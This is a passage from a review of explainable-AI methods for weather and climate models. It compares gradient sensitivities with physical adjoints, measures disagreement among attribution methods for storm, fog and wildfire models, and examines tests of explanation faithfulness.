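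A mismatch like this could arise because the network has learned the wrong sensitivities or because the explanation method measures them incorrectly, and comparing the explanation with physics doesn't show which. Chen, Zhan and colleagues therefore changed the starting states slightly and reran each network. The gradients closely predicted how the networks responded, so the explanations were faithful to the networks, and it was the networks' sensitivities that differed from the fluid's. This also affects estimates of uncertainty, which forecasters often make by running a model from many slightly different starting states. A network with the wrong sensitivities will spread those forecasts out in the wrong way.

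### Cyclone Xynthia and the jet stream

The real atmosphere has no exact adjoint, so researchers can only compare an AI model with the adjoint of a physics-based model, which has errors of its own.

Cyclone Xynthia killed more than 50 people in Europe in February 2010. For this storm, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, used an AI model called SFNO to calculate how the energy of the winds over the Bay of Biscay depended on the state of the atmosphere 36 hours earlier. They compared these sensitivities with those an earlier study had computed with the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based model.

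The maps looked very similar. In both, sensitivity to moisture was concentrated along a narrow filament inside an atmospheric river, and sensitivity to the north–south wind formed an S shape west of Portugal. When the researchers added a small disturbance to SFNO's starting conditions, using the pattern of the AI sensitivities, the storm's winds strengthened. Subtracting the disturbance weakened them by a similar amount. The physics-based model had behaved the same way in the earlier study.

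Baño-Medina and colleagues call the comparison "purely qualitative" because the two models used different starting data, grids and variables. The AI map was blurrier, and it included a sensitivity to humidity high in the atmosphere for which the researchers knew of no physical reason. Xynthia was in SFNO's training data, but it made up only 0.01% of the samples, so memorisation seems unlikely to explain the match.

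One storm is little evidence, but there are now more cases. In the workshop slides *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, Doyle and Lloveras (2026) report correlations of at least 0.7 between the sensitivities of AI and physics-based models in more than 100 cases, for forecasts of about 48 hours. At a correlation of 0.7, one sensitivity map accounts for about half of the variation in the other. They also used GraphCast, Google DeepMind's global weather model, to find the sources of error in a five-day forecast of Storm Pedro, which brought floods to France in February 2026. GraphCast's sensitivities tilted upstream with height, as adjoint sensitivities usually do. But physics-based adjoints do not work well over such long periods, so there was no reliable physics-based result to compare them with directly.

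GraphCast did much worse in a test in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024). The researchers disturbed the wind at one point in the core of a jet stream and followed the effect for six hours. In the physics-based model, MPAS-A, the disturbance moved downstream. GraphCast also produced a downstream effect, but a strong disturbance remained at the original point, which they consider unphysical.

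They then worked backwards from the temperature at the same point. In MPAS-A, this temperature depended on temperatures upstream six hours earlier. In GraphCast, it depended only on the earlier temperature at the point itself. GraphCast's sensitivities to wind were more realistic, though noisy. Its sensitivities to humidity were about ten times as strong as in MPAS-A. NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations for the large-scale flow with neural networks for processes such as cloud formation, had a realistic upstream pattern but noise at several heights.

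Tian and colleagues ruled out a calculation error with a standard check of GraphCast's gradients, in which the forward and backward calculations agreed to 15 digits. The saliency maps therefore described GraphCast correctly.

Some of the disagreement could come from the physics-based MPAS-A adjoint, which leaves out convection and other processes too small for the grid. GraphCast's gradients include their effects. Convection is one of the main ways moist air heats its surroundings, so leaving it out may explain part of the tenfold difference in humidity. The researchers chose some of their cases to limit this problem. The disturbance that stayed in place is harder to explain by the missing processes, since a jet stream should carry it away.

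These findings are compatible with those for Xynthia. Baño-Medina and colleagues explained the winds over a whole bay, while Tian and colleagues explained the temperature at one point, and averaging over an area tends to cancel noise. The two studies also used different AI models, forecast lengths and references. An AI model's sensitivities may identify the region that matters to a storm even if they are unreliable for individual grid cells.

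### Correcting the starting conditions

Researchers can also use gradients to correct a forecast after the outcome is known. They calculate how the forecast error depends on the starting conditions, shift them slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat. Vonich and Hakim (2026) review their earlier work with this method in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. Across 732 start times, the method cut the errors of GraphCast's ten-day forecasts by an average of 86%.

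Higgs and colleagues present this as an example of how gradients can expose errors in ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that supplied the starting conditions. But the improvement could also come from offsetting an error in the model. If a model always cools a region by 1°C too much, starting it 1°C too warm would produce a perfect forecast, even though the original starting temperature was correct.

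Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving GraphCast's corrected starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather. If the corrections had mainly removed errors from ERA5, Pangu-Weather should have improved by a similar amount, but its average error fell by at most 21%, on the fourth day. Much of the 86% improvement therefore seems to come from offsetting GraphCast's own faults.

In their new experiments, they left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast's weights to fit each ten-day period. This reduced the errors about as much as adjusting the starting conditions had. Adjusting both also worked, and the improvement was similar whether most of the correction went into the weights or into the starting conditions. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a better forecast whether the weights or the starting conditions were wrong.

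This problem is older than AI weather models. Vonich and Hakim describe earlier work with physics-based adjoints in which different ways of measuring the error led to very different corrections that improved the forecast by similar amounts. Even a perfectly calculated gradient would therefore not resolve the ambiguity.

To address this, they also tested changes to the starting conditions on Pangu-Weather. They accepted a change only if it improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise changed only GraphCast's weights. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%, while GraphCast's forecasts with both corrections stayed about as good. The accepted changes are more likely to be real corrections to the state of the atmosphere. However, the two models are not fully independent, because both were trained on ERA5 and may share some of its errors.

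The 86% figure is therefore good evidence that GraphCast's gradients describe how GraphCast behaves, since following them had the intended effect on its forecasts. It is weak evidence that the gradients are physically realistic, because a model with the unphysical sensitivities that Tian and colleagues found could still respond well to corrections tailored to it.

### Steering a simulated El Niño

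A suitable adjoint is even harder to obtain for El Niño because it involves months of interaction between ocean and atmosphere. Chen, Zhan and colleagues examined a network that forecasts El Niño up to 20 months ahead, without an adjoint for comparison. They averaged the network's sensitivities over 11 events and found patterns that fit established theory, including the weakening of the trade winds as the eastern Pacific warms. The patterns remained when they left out individual strong events, and the gradients correctly predicted how the network responded to larger changes. The researchers describe these results as consistent with known physics, not as direct validation.

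Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026) tested explanations more directly in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*. They used 12,000 years of output from the Zebiak–Cane model, a simplified physical model of the tropical Pacific, to train neural networks, setting aside 2,000 years for validation and testing. The networks forecast sea-surface temperature in the eastern Pacific ten months ahead and explained more than 95% of its variance. The researchers then imposed patterns from the explanations on the physical model to see whether an El Niño followed.

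They compared gradients, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP with a new method, AGOP, which combines gradients from the whole training record:

$$e(x) \propto G^{1/2}(x - \mu),\qquad G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla f(z_j)\,\nabla f(z_j)^{\top}$$

Here $x - \mu$ is the current state's departure from the average, and $G$ records which patterns the network responds to across the training states $z_j$. The method emphasises the parts of the current pattern that the network is usually sensitive to. For an extreme El Niño, it highlighted a deeper layer of warm water along the equator ten months earlier, as the leading theory of El Niño predicts. It also highlighted an area in the southeastern Pacific that the simplest version of the theory does not include.

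The researchers took ten ordinary states of the physical model and nudged each one over three months until the AGOP pattern was as strong as it had been before the extreme event. They let the model run freely for the next ten months. Nine of the ten runs ended between 4.33°C and 4.59°C above normal, close to the 4.45°C of the original event, and the other reached 3.16°C. In the equivalent experiment for La Niña, all nine runs that they could complete cooled by 1.46°C to 1.86°C, compared with 2.14°C in the original event.

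Patterns from plain gradients also moved the model in the intended direction every time, while those from Integrated Gradients and SHAP were less consistent. An example from Hui and colleagues shows why. If the output is $x_1 - x_2$ and the inputs are 1 and −1, each input contributes +1 to the prediction of 2, so the attribution scores are 1 and 1. Raising both inputs by the same amount, as those scores might suggest, does not change the output. A steering test therefore penalises attribution methods for failing to show how to change the output, which they do not measure.

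The successful runs are stronger evidence of physical relevance than a plausible map, because the physical model does not use the network. But they do not show that the highlighted pattern produced the effect alone. The researchers chose nudges that resembled the model's normal variations, so other features that usually accompany the pattern probably changed with it. Nudges based on the average state before the strongest 10% of past events, which requires no neural network to calculate, also moved the model in the right direction every time, and for La Niña they worked about as well as those based on AGOP. The Zebiak–Cane model is also a simplification, and Hui and colleagues warn that the area in the southeastern Pacific may exist only in that model.

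## Disagreement measured in models of storms, fires, floods and heat

Most models that predict tornadoes, fog or wildfires have no known formula or physics-based adjoint to check an explanation against. Researchers can still apply several explanation methods to the same model and measure how much the results differ. This shows how often a forecaster is likely to meet conflicting explanations, but not which one is right.

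### Measures of disagreement

Suppose a model predicts a 30% chance of wildfire, compared with 10% for the baseline. Two methods each divide the extra 20 percentage points into scores for five inputs. Each input's rank depends on the size of its score, ignoring the sign.

| Input | Score, method A | Rank, method A | Score, method B | Rank, method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | +14 | 1 | +6 | 2 |
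| Soil moisture | −9 | 2 | +8 | 1 |
| Wind | +7 | 3 | +2 | 4 |
| Humidity | +5 | 4 | +3 | 3 |
| Slope | +3 | 5 | +1 | 5 |

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked inputs that both lists contain. For k = 3, both lists contain temperature and soil moisture, so the overlap is 2/3. Rank agreement is the share of the top k that have the same rank in both lists. It is 0 here, or 2/3 if ranks that differ by one place count as a match. Sign agreement is the share of the top k that appear in both lists with the same sign. Only temperature does, so sign agreement is 1/3.

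Rank correlation compares the whole lists. With $d_i$ as the difference between the two ranks of input $i$ and $n$ as the number of inputs, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. The same two explanations score anywhere from 0 to 0.8 depending on the measure, and the high rank correlation does not reflect their disagreement about whether soil moisture raised or lowered the risk. The overlap also depends on k, and would be perfect with k = 5 because both lists would contain every input.

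Sarpong and Commey describe the best-known measurement, in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks. The median rank correlations were below 0.5, even between methods that many people treat as interchangeable. But Sarpong and Commey point out that the most commonly reported disagreements, such as those between saliency and a version of SHAP, are harmless, because the methods compute different quantities.

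### Tornadoes, hail, wind and freezing roads

Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2022) made the most thorough measurement for severe weather in *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 1*. They explained four models, three of which predict whether a storm will produce a report of a tornado, severe hail or severe wind. These three take their inputs from the Warn-on-Forecast System, an experimental US system that runs many slightly different forecasts on a 3 km grid. The inputs describe the storm, its surroundings and the shape of its predicted track over 30 minutes. The fourth model uses 30 inputs, such as air temperature and sunlight, to predict whether a road surface is below freezing.

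The three storm models are logistic regressions, which add up weighted inputs and convert the total into a probability. Anyone can read the weights, so the disagreements that follow can't come from the hidden workings of a deep network. The road model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

The researchers ranked the storm models' inputs in nine ways. Four were versions of permutation importance. The ordinary version shuffles one input at a time. A "forward" version starts with every input shuffled and restores one at a time, which shows how well the model does with that input alone. Each has a "multipass" variant, which leaves the top input shuffled (or restored) while it looks for the next. The other five rankings came from:

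- SAGE, which applies Shapley values to the model's skill instead of its predictions
- the regression weights
- SHAP scores
- scores from LIME's local linear models
- the amount by which the average prediction varies with each input

For the road model, they also used two methods designed for decision trees.

On average, two methods shared 6 of their top 10 inputs but agreed on the ranks of only 2 or 3, even though Flora and colleagues counted ranks one place apart as a match. This is better than chance, since two random rankings of the road model's 30 inputs would share about 3.3 of their top 10 and match about one rank. A forecaster could reasonably trust a claim that an input is among the ten most important, but not a claim that it ranks third.

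The methods ranked different inputs to the tornado model as most important. The ordinary and multipass versions of permutation importance put the north–south wind near the ground first. The method based on how much predictions vary put the length of the storm track first, and the others put rotation in the lowest 2 km of the storm first. All three are physically plausible, so a meteorologist who saw only one ranking would have had no reason to doubt it.

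Part of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Permutation importance and SAGE measure how much an input contributes to the model's skill, while SHAP, LIME and the weights measure how much it contributes to the predictions. An input can change predictions a lot without improving them. This difference can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because the average disagreement between the two groups of methods was about the same as the average across all pairs of methods.

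Correlation between inputs probably explains much of the rest. If the inputs were independent, ordinary permutation importance and the regression weights should give identical rankings. They agreed fairly well on which inputs belonged in the top ten, but on few of the exact ranks. Several inputs to the hail model measure storm strength, including updraft speed and radar reflectivity (how strongly the storm reflects a radar beam). Shuffling one of them reduces the model's performance only slightly while the others remain intact, so all of them can rank below a less informative input that has no substitute.

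Rank agreement was higher for the wind and road models than for the tornado and hail models. Flora and colleagues link this to weaker interactions between inputs in the wind and road models. When an input has much the same effect in every case, different methods are more likely to summarise it similarly. They also suspect that some methods are less accurate than others, which they test in the second part of their study.

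### Why effect curves agree better

The researchers also compared curves that show how the predicted probability changes as one input goes from low to high. Five methods can produce such a curve. Partial dependence, for example, sets the input to the same value in every case, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. Accumulated local effects makes only small changes to cases whose value for that input is already close to the one being examined, which avoids most off-manifold inputs.

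These curves agreed much better than the rankings. One reason is that a ranking exaggerates small differences. A tiny error can swap the ranks of two inputs with importances of 0.100 and 0.101, but it would hardly move a curve. Each point on a curve is also usually an average over many cases. Partial dependence was the least consistent method, especially for the storm models, whose inputs are more strongly correlated than those of the road model.

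The measure of agreement was also lenient. Flora and colleagues subtracted the typical difference between two curves from 1, so two probability curves that never differ by more than 0.1 score at least 0.9, even if one rises and the other falls. The high scores therefore can't be compared directly with the 6 in 10 for rankings.

For extreme events, the more important limitation is that the curves diverge mostly where there are few cases. All the methods linked higher radar reflectivity to a higher chance of severe hail, but the size of the effect became uncertain at the highest values. In the tornado model, accumulated local effects gave strong rotation a larger effect than SHAP did. The observed frequency of tornadoes supported the larger effect, which suggests that SHAP underestimated the influence of rotation in the most dangerous storms.

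### Regrouping the inputs of a fog model

Flora and colleagues suggest explaining correlated inputs in groups. When they did this, measurements from inside the storm mattered most. Measurements of the storm's surroundings gave the models little skill by themselves, but removing them made the forecasts worse.

The choice of groups can reverse the ranking of inputs. Suppose a model adds the average temperature of ten neighbouring cells, which always have the same temperature, to half the reading of a humidity sensor. Temperature and humidity are independent and vary by the same amount, and the model's forecasts are exact. Shuffling all ten cells together increases the squared error by, say, 1 unit. Shuffling the humidity sensor changes the forecast half as much, which adds 0.25. Shuffling a single cell changes the forecast a tenth as much as shuffling all ten, which adds 0.01, or 0.1 summed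 over the ten cells. Temperature is therefore four times as important as humidity if the researcher shuffles the cells together, but less than half as important if the researcher shuffles them separately and adds the scores.

Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023), in *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, found such a reversal in FogNet, a deep network that forecasts fog 24 hours ahead at an airport on the Texas coast. Its input is 384 maps of 32 by 32 cells, which show quantities such as wind, humidity and temperature at various heights and times. The maps fall into five groups of physically related quantities.

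The researchers applied permutation importance to whole groups, to single maps and to small patches within each map. The group containing surface moisture, visibility and vertical air movement was the least important of the five groups when they shuffled whole groups, but the most important when they shuffled maps or patches and added up the scores.

The group with temperature and relative humidity at different heights changed in the opposite direction: it mattered as a whole, but its patches had almost no importance. Krell and colleagues convincingly attribute this to temperature inversions, in which air gets warmer with height. Fog often forms under an inversion, and no single temperature reading can reveal one. Shuffling a small patch at one height leaves most of the inversion intact in the network's input.

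They conclude that each grouping tests something different, and that comparing the results shows the scale of the patterns a network has learned. If a group matters much more than the sum of its parts, the network probably relies on a large pattern. This is a useful way to treat disagreement, although some of the differences could be noise. Each run on patches took 80 hours, so they could do only three, and the maps had little in common. The totals for each of the 384 quantities were more stable.

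Retraining FogNet with one input value removed at a time would avoid unrealistic combinations of inputs, but doing this for all 393,216 values would take about 90 years of computation. The researchers instead retrained it without each of the five groups of inputs in turn, and the groups then appeared about equally important. FogNet can evidently learn to replace most of the information it loses. Retraining therefore shows which inputs a new network needs, which may differ from those the original network used.

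### How recent studies explain extremes

Few applied studies compare explanation methods this carefully. Most train a model, apply one or two methods and check whether the result makes physical sense.

In *From Black Box to Insight*, Vu, Wu and colleagues (2025) predicted wildfires with five models. Their larger dataset contained 25,722 cases from the Mediterranean, each with 24 inputs over 30 days. SHAP ranked temperature as the most important input in all five models, and the neural networks relied mostly on the last few days. LIME broadly agreed with SHAP about weather inputs but differed on fixed ones such as population and land cover.

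Vu and colleagues report that the soil moisture index lowered the predicted fire risk on average in one network and raised it in another, although the two were almost equally accurate (87.0% and 87.5%). They describe the two networks' explanations as consistent overall, which is true of temperature but not of soil moisture. A positive score does not necessarily mean that a network links wet soil to fire, since unusually dry soil could also raise the prediction above the baseline. But a fire agency that wanted to know whether soil conditions had added to the danger would get opposite answers from the two networks. Each average covered only the fires that network predicted correctly, so the difference could partly come from a different mix of fires.

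The explanation method was the same, so this conflict is between models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) isolates the effect of model type by applying SHAP to different types of model that make matching predictions, and finds that their attributions can still differ.

As a further check, Vu and colleagues retrained one network on only the ten inputs with the highest SHAP scores. Its accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 80.1% for the ten inputs with the lowest scores and 87.2% for all 24. The scores therefore carried some information, but the lowest-scoring inputs were nearly as useful, and the network trained on them was more accurate than either tree-based method with all 24 inputs. Many of the inputs must contain overlapping information, and rankings are least stable when they do.

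In *Explainable Earth Surface Forecasting under Extreme Events*, Pellicer-Valero, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2024) used a network to predict how green an area's vegetation would be five days later from satellite images and weather data. They explained its predictions for 24 sites during the heatwave and drought in central South America in October 2020, and for the same sites a year earlier. In the ordinary year, the seasonal averages of temperature and air pressure had the highest scores among the weather inputs. During the event, unusual values of evaporation and of the heat carried by evaporating water had the highest scores.

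The change is plausible, but it rests on Integrated Gradients alone. Pellicer-Valero and colleagues chose that method after initial trials of others, including Input×Gradient, and report no test of the explanations. They approximated the integral with nine steps, which can leave noticeable errors if the model has sharp thresholds. The paper gives zero as an example of a baseline, and the researchers scaled the weather data so that zero is close to the lowest value in the training set. If they used that baseline, the scores compare the heatwave with conditions that probably never occur, in which every weather input is near its lowest value at the same time. They acknowledge that they could not always relate the explanations to what is known about vegetation.

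Some studies mainly test explanations by whether they agree with existing knowledge. Wei, Bora and colleagues (2025), in *XAI4Extremes*, mapped the weather patterns that a network associated with coming heatwaves in Indochina. They compared the maps with what meteorologists already knew, then grouped them by period to look for effects of climate change. *Evaluating the Alignment Between GeoAI Explanations and Domain Knowledge* (2026) makes the comparison more systematic for networks that map floods from satellite images. It calculates SHAP scores for groups of image channels and compares them with reference explanations based on expert knowledge. This can reveal that a network relies on the wrong channels. But when the two disagree, the SHAP explanation may be wrong, or it may correctly describe a network that works in an unexpected way.

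In *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions*, Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026) predicted changes in hurricane wind speed using data on 637 storms and the text that human forecasters write about each storm. Adding the text reduced the average error of 24-hour forecasts from 9.89 to 8.90 knots. They used Integrated Gradients to score how much each word mattered in three example forecasts, including one that the text had made worse, and tested these explanations by checking that the scores added up to the right total.

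Azizi and colleagues also removed parts of the text and measured the loss of skill. Hiding the numbers reduced the share of variance that the text-only model explained by 0.014, from about 0.50. Removing sentences with words about intensity reduced it by 0.364. The second test also shortened the text, so it doesn't isolate the effect of particular words, but it supports the conclusion that the model relies on this vocabulary. They don't claim that their tests identify causes. The forecasters' text includes their expectations, so a model may predict strengthening simply because a forecaster already had.

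*Physically Explainable Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting*, a 2023 study of the first signs of thunderstorms in satellite images, used SHAP with three baselines. The results show how the explanation changes with the baseline, but a fault in SHAP itself could affect all three.

| Study | Prediction explained | Methods reported | Check on the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vu and colleagues | Wildfires | SHAP and LIME | Comparison of the two methods; retraining on selected inputs |
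| Pellicer-Valero and colleagues | Vegetation in heat and drought | Integrated Gradients | None reported |
| Wei and colleagues | Heatwaves | Relevance maps | Comparison with existing knowledge |
| *Evaluating the Alignment* | Flooded areas in satellite images | SHAP for groups of channels | Comparison with expert-based references |
| Azizi and colleagues | Hurricane intensity | Integrated Gradients and removal of text | Sum of scores; loss of skill without parts of the text |
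| *Physically Explainable Deep Learning* | Start of thunderstorms | SHAP | Three baselines |

### What agreement proves

In the experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues on temperature maps, Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP agreed closely whichever baseline they shared. Such agreement suggests that neither calculation went badly wrong, but it can't show that the baseline was sensible.

Methods can also agree because they share a weakness. In the three storm models Flora and colleagues studied, SAGE and the single-pass forward version of permutation importance had perfect rank agreement. The forward version shuffles all the other inputs, which destroys interactions between them, so the researchers suspect that SAGE also failed to account for interactions.

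An accurate explanation of a model can still be misleading about the weather. In the hail model, the curves for radar reflectivity between 3 and 5 km above the ground ran in the opposite direction to the observed frequency of hail. Flora and colleagues attribute this to a closely correlated input, the reflectivity of the whole storm column, which had the expected effect. A regression can give two such inputs opposite effects that partly cancel out and still forecast well. Using more explanation methods would not have corrected this, because the error about the weather was in the model.

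In one of the fire networks, SHAP and LIME agreed that the soil moisture index raised the predicted risk, but in the other, SHAP indicated that it lowered the predicted risk. Agreement is most informative when the methods work differently, as with the word scores and the removal of sentences in the hurricane study, but even then it is evidence only about the model being explained.

### What rarity does to an explanation

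Rare events make all these comparisons harder, partly because an average over all cases mostly reflects the cases without the event. No fog formed in 96% of FogNet's test cases, and its average output was 0.048, far below the 0.8 needed to forecast fog. SHAP scores averaged over the whole test set made the five groups of inputs look about equally influential. When Krell and colleagues separated the cases by outcome, the group with surface moisture and vertical air movement had the most influence on forecasts of fog.

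Unbalanced classes also make permutation importance depend on the measure of skill. Suppose a model correctly predicts all 40 foggy days and all 960 clear days in a test. Shuffling one input makes it miss 20 of the foggy days, while shuffling another causes 30 false alarms. Accuracy falls by 2 percentage points in the first case and 3 in the second, so the second input looks more important. But if the measure is the share of foggy days that the model predicts, skill falls by 50 percentage points in the first case and does not change in the second.

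Krell and colleagues used three skill scores suited to unbalanced data, and even these sometimes produced different rankings. When they shuffled one map at a time and ranked only the maps for the end of the 24-hour forecast, the gap between temperature and dew point (the temperature at which air becomes saturated) came first on two of the scores, and sea-surface temperature came first on the third. Flora and colleagues used a measure that ignores correct forecasts of no event, so thousands of quiet cases do not dominate the result.

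Choosing which cases to use when calculating importance is also difficult. Flora and colleagues used the training data, because a test set may not contain the rare conditions a model has learned to use. For example, if a road model relies heavily on temperatures below −10°C and the test winter is mild, the test data will not show that reliance. But importance calculated on the training data can also reflect patterns that the model has memorised and that will not help it predict new events.

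Many studies explain only successful forecasts. Vu and colleagues used correctly predicted fires, and the thunderstorm study used its 100 best hits, all with predicted probabilities close to 1. This makes the explanations cleaner, but it favours cases with the usual warning signs, and a forecaster may most need to know why a model missed an event.

Finally, there may be too few events to give a reliable average. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent cases, so an average over 100 events is ten times as precise as a result from one. Nearby sites affected by the same event are not independent. The 24 sites in the South American study all experienced the same heatwave, so we can learn little from them about whether another heatwave would produce similar scores.

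Radiation fog forms when the ground cools on clear nights. In the cases that Krell and colleagues explained, FogNet predicted it correctly once and missed it ten times. The network did better with advection fog, which forms when moist air moves over a cooler surface, with 50 hits and 34 misses. The researchers suspect that it applied the pattern it had learned from advection fog to every type, since false alarms showed a similar contrast between air and sea temperature. That would explain the misses, but one hit is too few to show whether the network had learned anything specific about radiation fog.

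## Scoring explanations when the right answer is unknown

Nobody knows the right explanation for a FogNet fog forecast, so researchers have nothing to compare a SHAP map with. They can still test whether the map has properties that a correct one should have. If it gives surface moisture the highest score, for instance, changing the surface moisture should change the forecast. The software library Quantus offers more than 30 such tests, according to *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026). Each test gives an explanation a numerical rating and relies on an assumption that can fail in extreme weather.

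### Replacing the highest-scoring inputs

In a deletion test, the researcher ranks the grid cells by their scores, replaces the top 1% with a neutral value, such as the long-term average, and runs the model again. The researcher then does the same with the top 2%, 3% and so on. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should change quickly. An insertion test starts from a neutral map and restores the highest-scoring cells first.

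A related test, faithfulness correlation, uses random groups of cells. For each group $S$, the researcher adds up the scores $\phi_i$ and compares the total with the change in the output when neutral values replace the whole group:

$$\operatorname{corr}_S\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\ f(x)-f(x_{S\to\text{neutral}})\Bigr)$$

The choice of neutral values can decide whether an explanation passes. In the flood model, 80 mm of rain and 60 mm of water in the soil produce 40 mm of runoff. Replacing the rain with an ordinary day's 20 mm removes all of the runoff, while replacing the soil water with an ordinary day's 50 mm removes only 10 mm, so an explanation that ranks rain first passes. But if the neutral values come from the storm on dry soil, replacing the rain changes nothing and replacing the soil water removes all 40 mm, so the same explanation fails.

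An attribution method has an advantage if its baseline happens to match the test's neutral values. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) objects more generally that many of these tests mainly measure how similar the explanation method is to the test, which is assumed to be correct.

Deletion also creates off-manifold inputs. For example, if a researcher replaces the low pressure at the centre of a cyclone with an average value, the input still contains the cyclone's winds but not the low pressure that accompanies them. Higgs and colleagues point out that changing one input to an Earth system model independently of the others generally breaks physical consistency.

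They suggest instead changing "super-features", physically coherent groups such as linked variables or a continuous structure on the map. For the cyclone, this would mean weakening the pressure, wind and temperature patterns together. The test then can't distinguish between members of the group, and someone still has to choose the groups. In FogNet, the choice of groups reversed a ranking.

Another fix is to choose the replacement values by experiment. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) did this for networks that process scanned documents. It replaced 10% to 80% of the inputs at random with different kinds of neutral value and measured how well the networks still performed. A forecaster could do the same with weather maps, but a replacement that barely harms performance may also keep much of the original information.

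### Retraining after deletion

Retraining is a more thorough way to avoid unfamiliar inputs. In a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), the researcher deletes the highest-scoring inputs from every case in the training data, trains a new network on what is left and measures the loss of skill. The new network was trained on maps with missing cells, so they are no longer unfamiliar inputs.

But ROAR tests a different network from the one that needs explaining. If the original model used only one of two identical sensors, a model retrained without that sensor will use the other and forecast just as well, so the test wrongly suggests that the first sensor did not matter. As with FogNet, retraining shows which sets of inputs are enough for a good forecast, and correlated weather data usually contain many such sets.

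Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 2*, used retraining to test how explanation methods ranked the inputs to their models of tornadoes, hail, wind and freezing roads. For each of the four datasets, they drew 5,000 random subsets of the inputs and trained a new model on each. They then added up the importance scores each explanation method had given to the inputs in a subset. If a method's scores are faithful, subsets with higher totals should produce more skilful models.

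With all the original inputs, most methods did well and differed little. SHAP was among the best on all four datasets and SAGE was the worst. The single-pass forward version of permutation importance also did poorly. It had agreed perfectly with SAGE on the storm models in the first part of the study, and the poor results for both support the suspicion that they agreed because they shared a weakness.

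Some of the high marks were probably automatic, because a larger subset of inputs usually has a higher total score and also produces a better model. Even a method that gave every input the same score would appear to predict skill, so Flora and colleagues also compared models trained on each method's 15 highest-ranked and 15 lowest-ranked inputs. This removed the effect of subset size and changed the results. LIME best separated useful from useless inputs for hail, and multipass forward permutation importance did so for wind. For wind, SHAP did poorly, although it had been among the best methods in the first test.

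They also removed correlated inputs to make the models easier to explain. This cut the storm models from 113 inputs to about 30 or fewer, and the road model from 30 to 11, with almost no loss of skill. The explanation methods then disagreed much less about the ranks of the top inputs. The spread in ranks fell by a factor of ten for hail and two to three for the others, though part of this drop was inevitable because a shorter list has fewer possible ranks. Ordinary permutation importance became the most faithful method.

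Disagreement also fell in some cases when the researchers dropped the less faithful methods. For the original hail model, the three best methods had only a fifth of the spread expected from any three methods. For wind and road temperature, choosing the best methods made almost no difference.

Removing correlated inputs seems a good idea when building a model, but it doesn't explain a model already in use. The original tornado and wind models relied mostly on conditions near the ground, such as rotation in the lowest 2 km, while the smaller models relied more on hail size and on conditions higher in the storm. Both sets of inputs are physically plausible. In the original hail model, reflectivity between 3 and 5 km tied for first in the median ranking because it offset the effects of related inputs. The smaller hail model didn't use it and forecast about as well.

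### Small changes to the input

Robustness tests add a little noise to the input and measure how much the explanation changes. One version, the local Lipschitz estimate, looks for the worst case among many small changes $\delta$:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\rVert}{\lVert \delta\rVert}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the set of scores for input $x$, and the double bars denote the size of a change. A lower value means a more stable explanation. Another version, average sensitivity, uses the average change instead of the largest.

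It is reasonable on most days to assume that similar weather should have similar explanations. Higgs and colleagues argue that this assumption may be wrong near a tipping point or critical threshold, where a tiny change in conditions can have a large effect. An unstable explanation may be realistic in such cases.

In the flood model, the robustness test detects a fault in Input×Gradient but also penalises saliency for a correct result. When an extra 0.2 mm of water in the soil takes the total just past the threshold, Input×Gradient's scores jump, giving a ratio of about 412 in the formula. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero, has a ratio of about 0.4. Saliency has a ratio of about 7 because its scores for both inputs jump from 0 to 1. That jump is correct, since more rain adds runoff only above the threshold, and it occurs when a flood forecaster most needs the information.

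An explanation can also be perfectly robust and worthless. A map that always highlighted the tropics, whatever the weather, would never change at all.

### Scrambling the network

Randomisation tests check whether an explanation map depends on the network's training. The researcher takes the trained network, randomises its weights one layer at a time and explains the same prediction again. The map should change, because the network no longer contains what it learned. If it still looks the same, it must reflect something other than the training, such as the outline of the storm in the input.

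A second version keeps the network unchanged and explains a different output. If a network sorts storms into "tornado" and "no tornado", the explanations of the two outputs should differ.

Passing only shows that the explanation depends on the network. A method could depend on the weights in the wrong way and still pass. Failing is more informative, but a good method can fail the second version when the possible answers are similar, because the network may correctly use the same regions for each.

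### Short explanations and expected regions

Complexity tests favour explanations that concentrate on a few inputs. One measure is the entropy of the scores, after converting each into its share $p_i$ of the total:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If four cells share the credit equally, the entropy is 1.39. If one has 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.17, and a lower score counts as better. The second map is easier to read, but that doesn't make it more likely to be right. A drought that covers half a continent may have causes spread over an ocean, and a network that detects them would need a complex explanation.

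Localisation tests require the researcher to mark a region that should matter. The score is the share of the explanation's highest-ranked cells that fall inside it. The test assumes the network uses the expected region, which is often what the researcher wants to find out. If a network predicts heatwaves from an irrelevant pattern on the other side of the world, a faithful explanation will fail the test.

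### Two networks that date temperature maps

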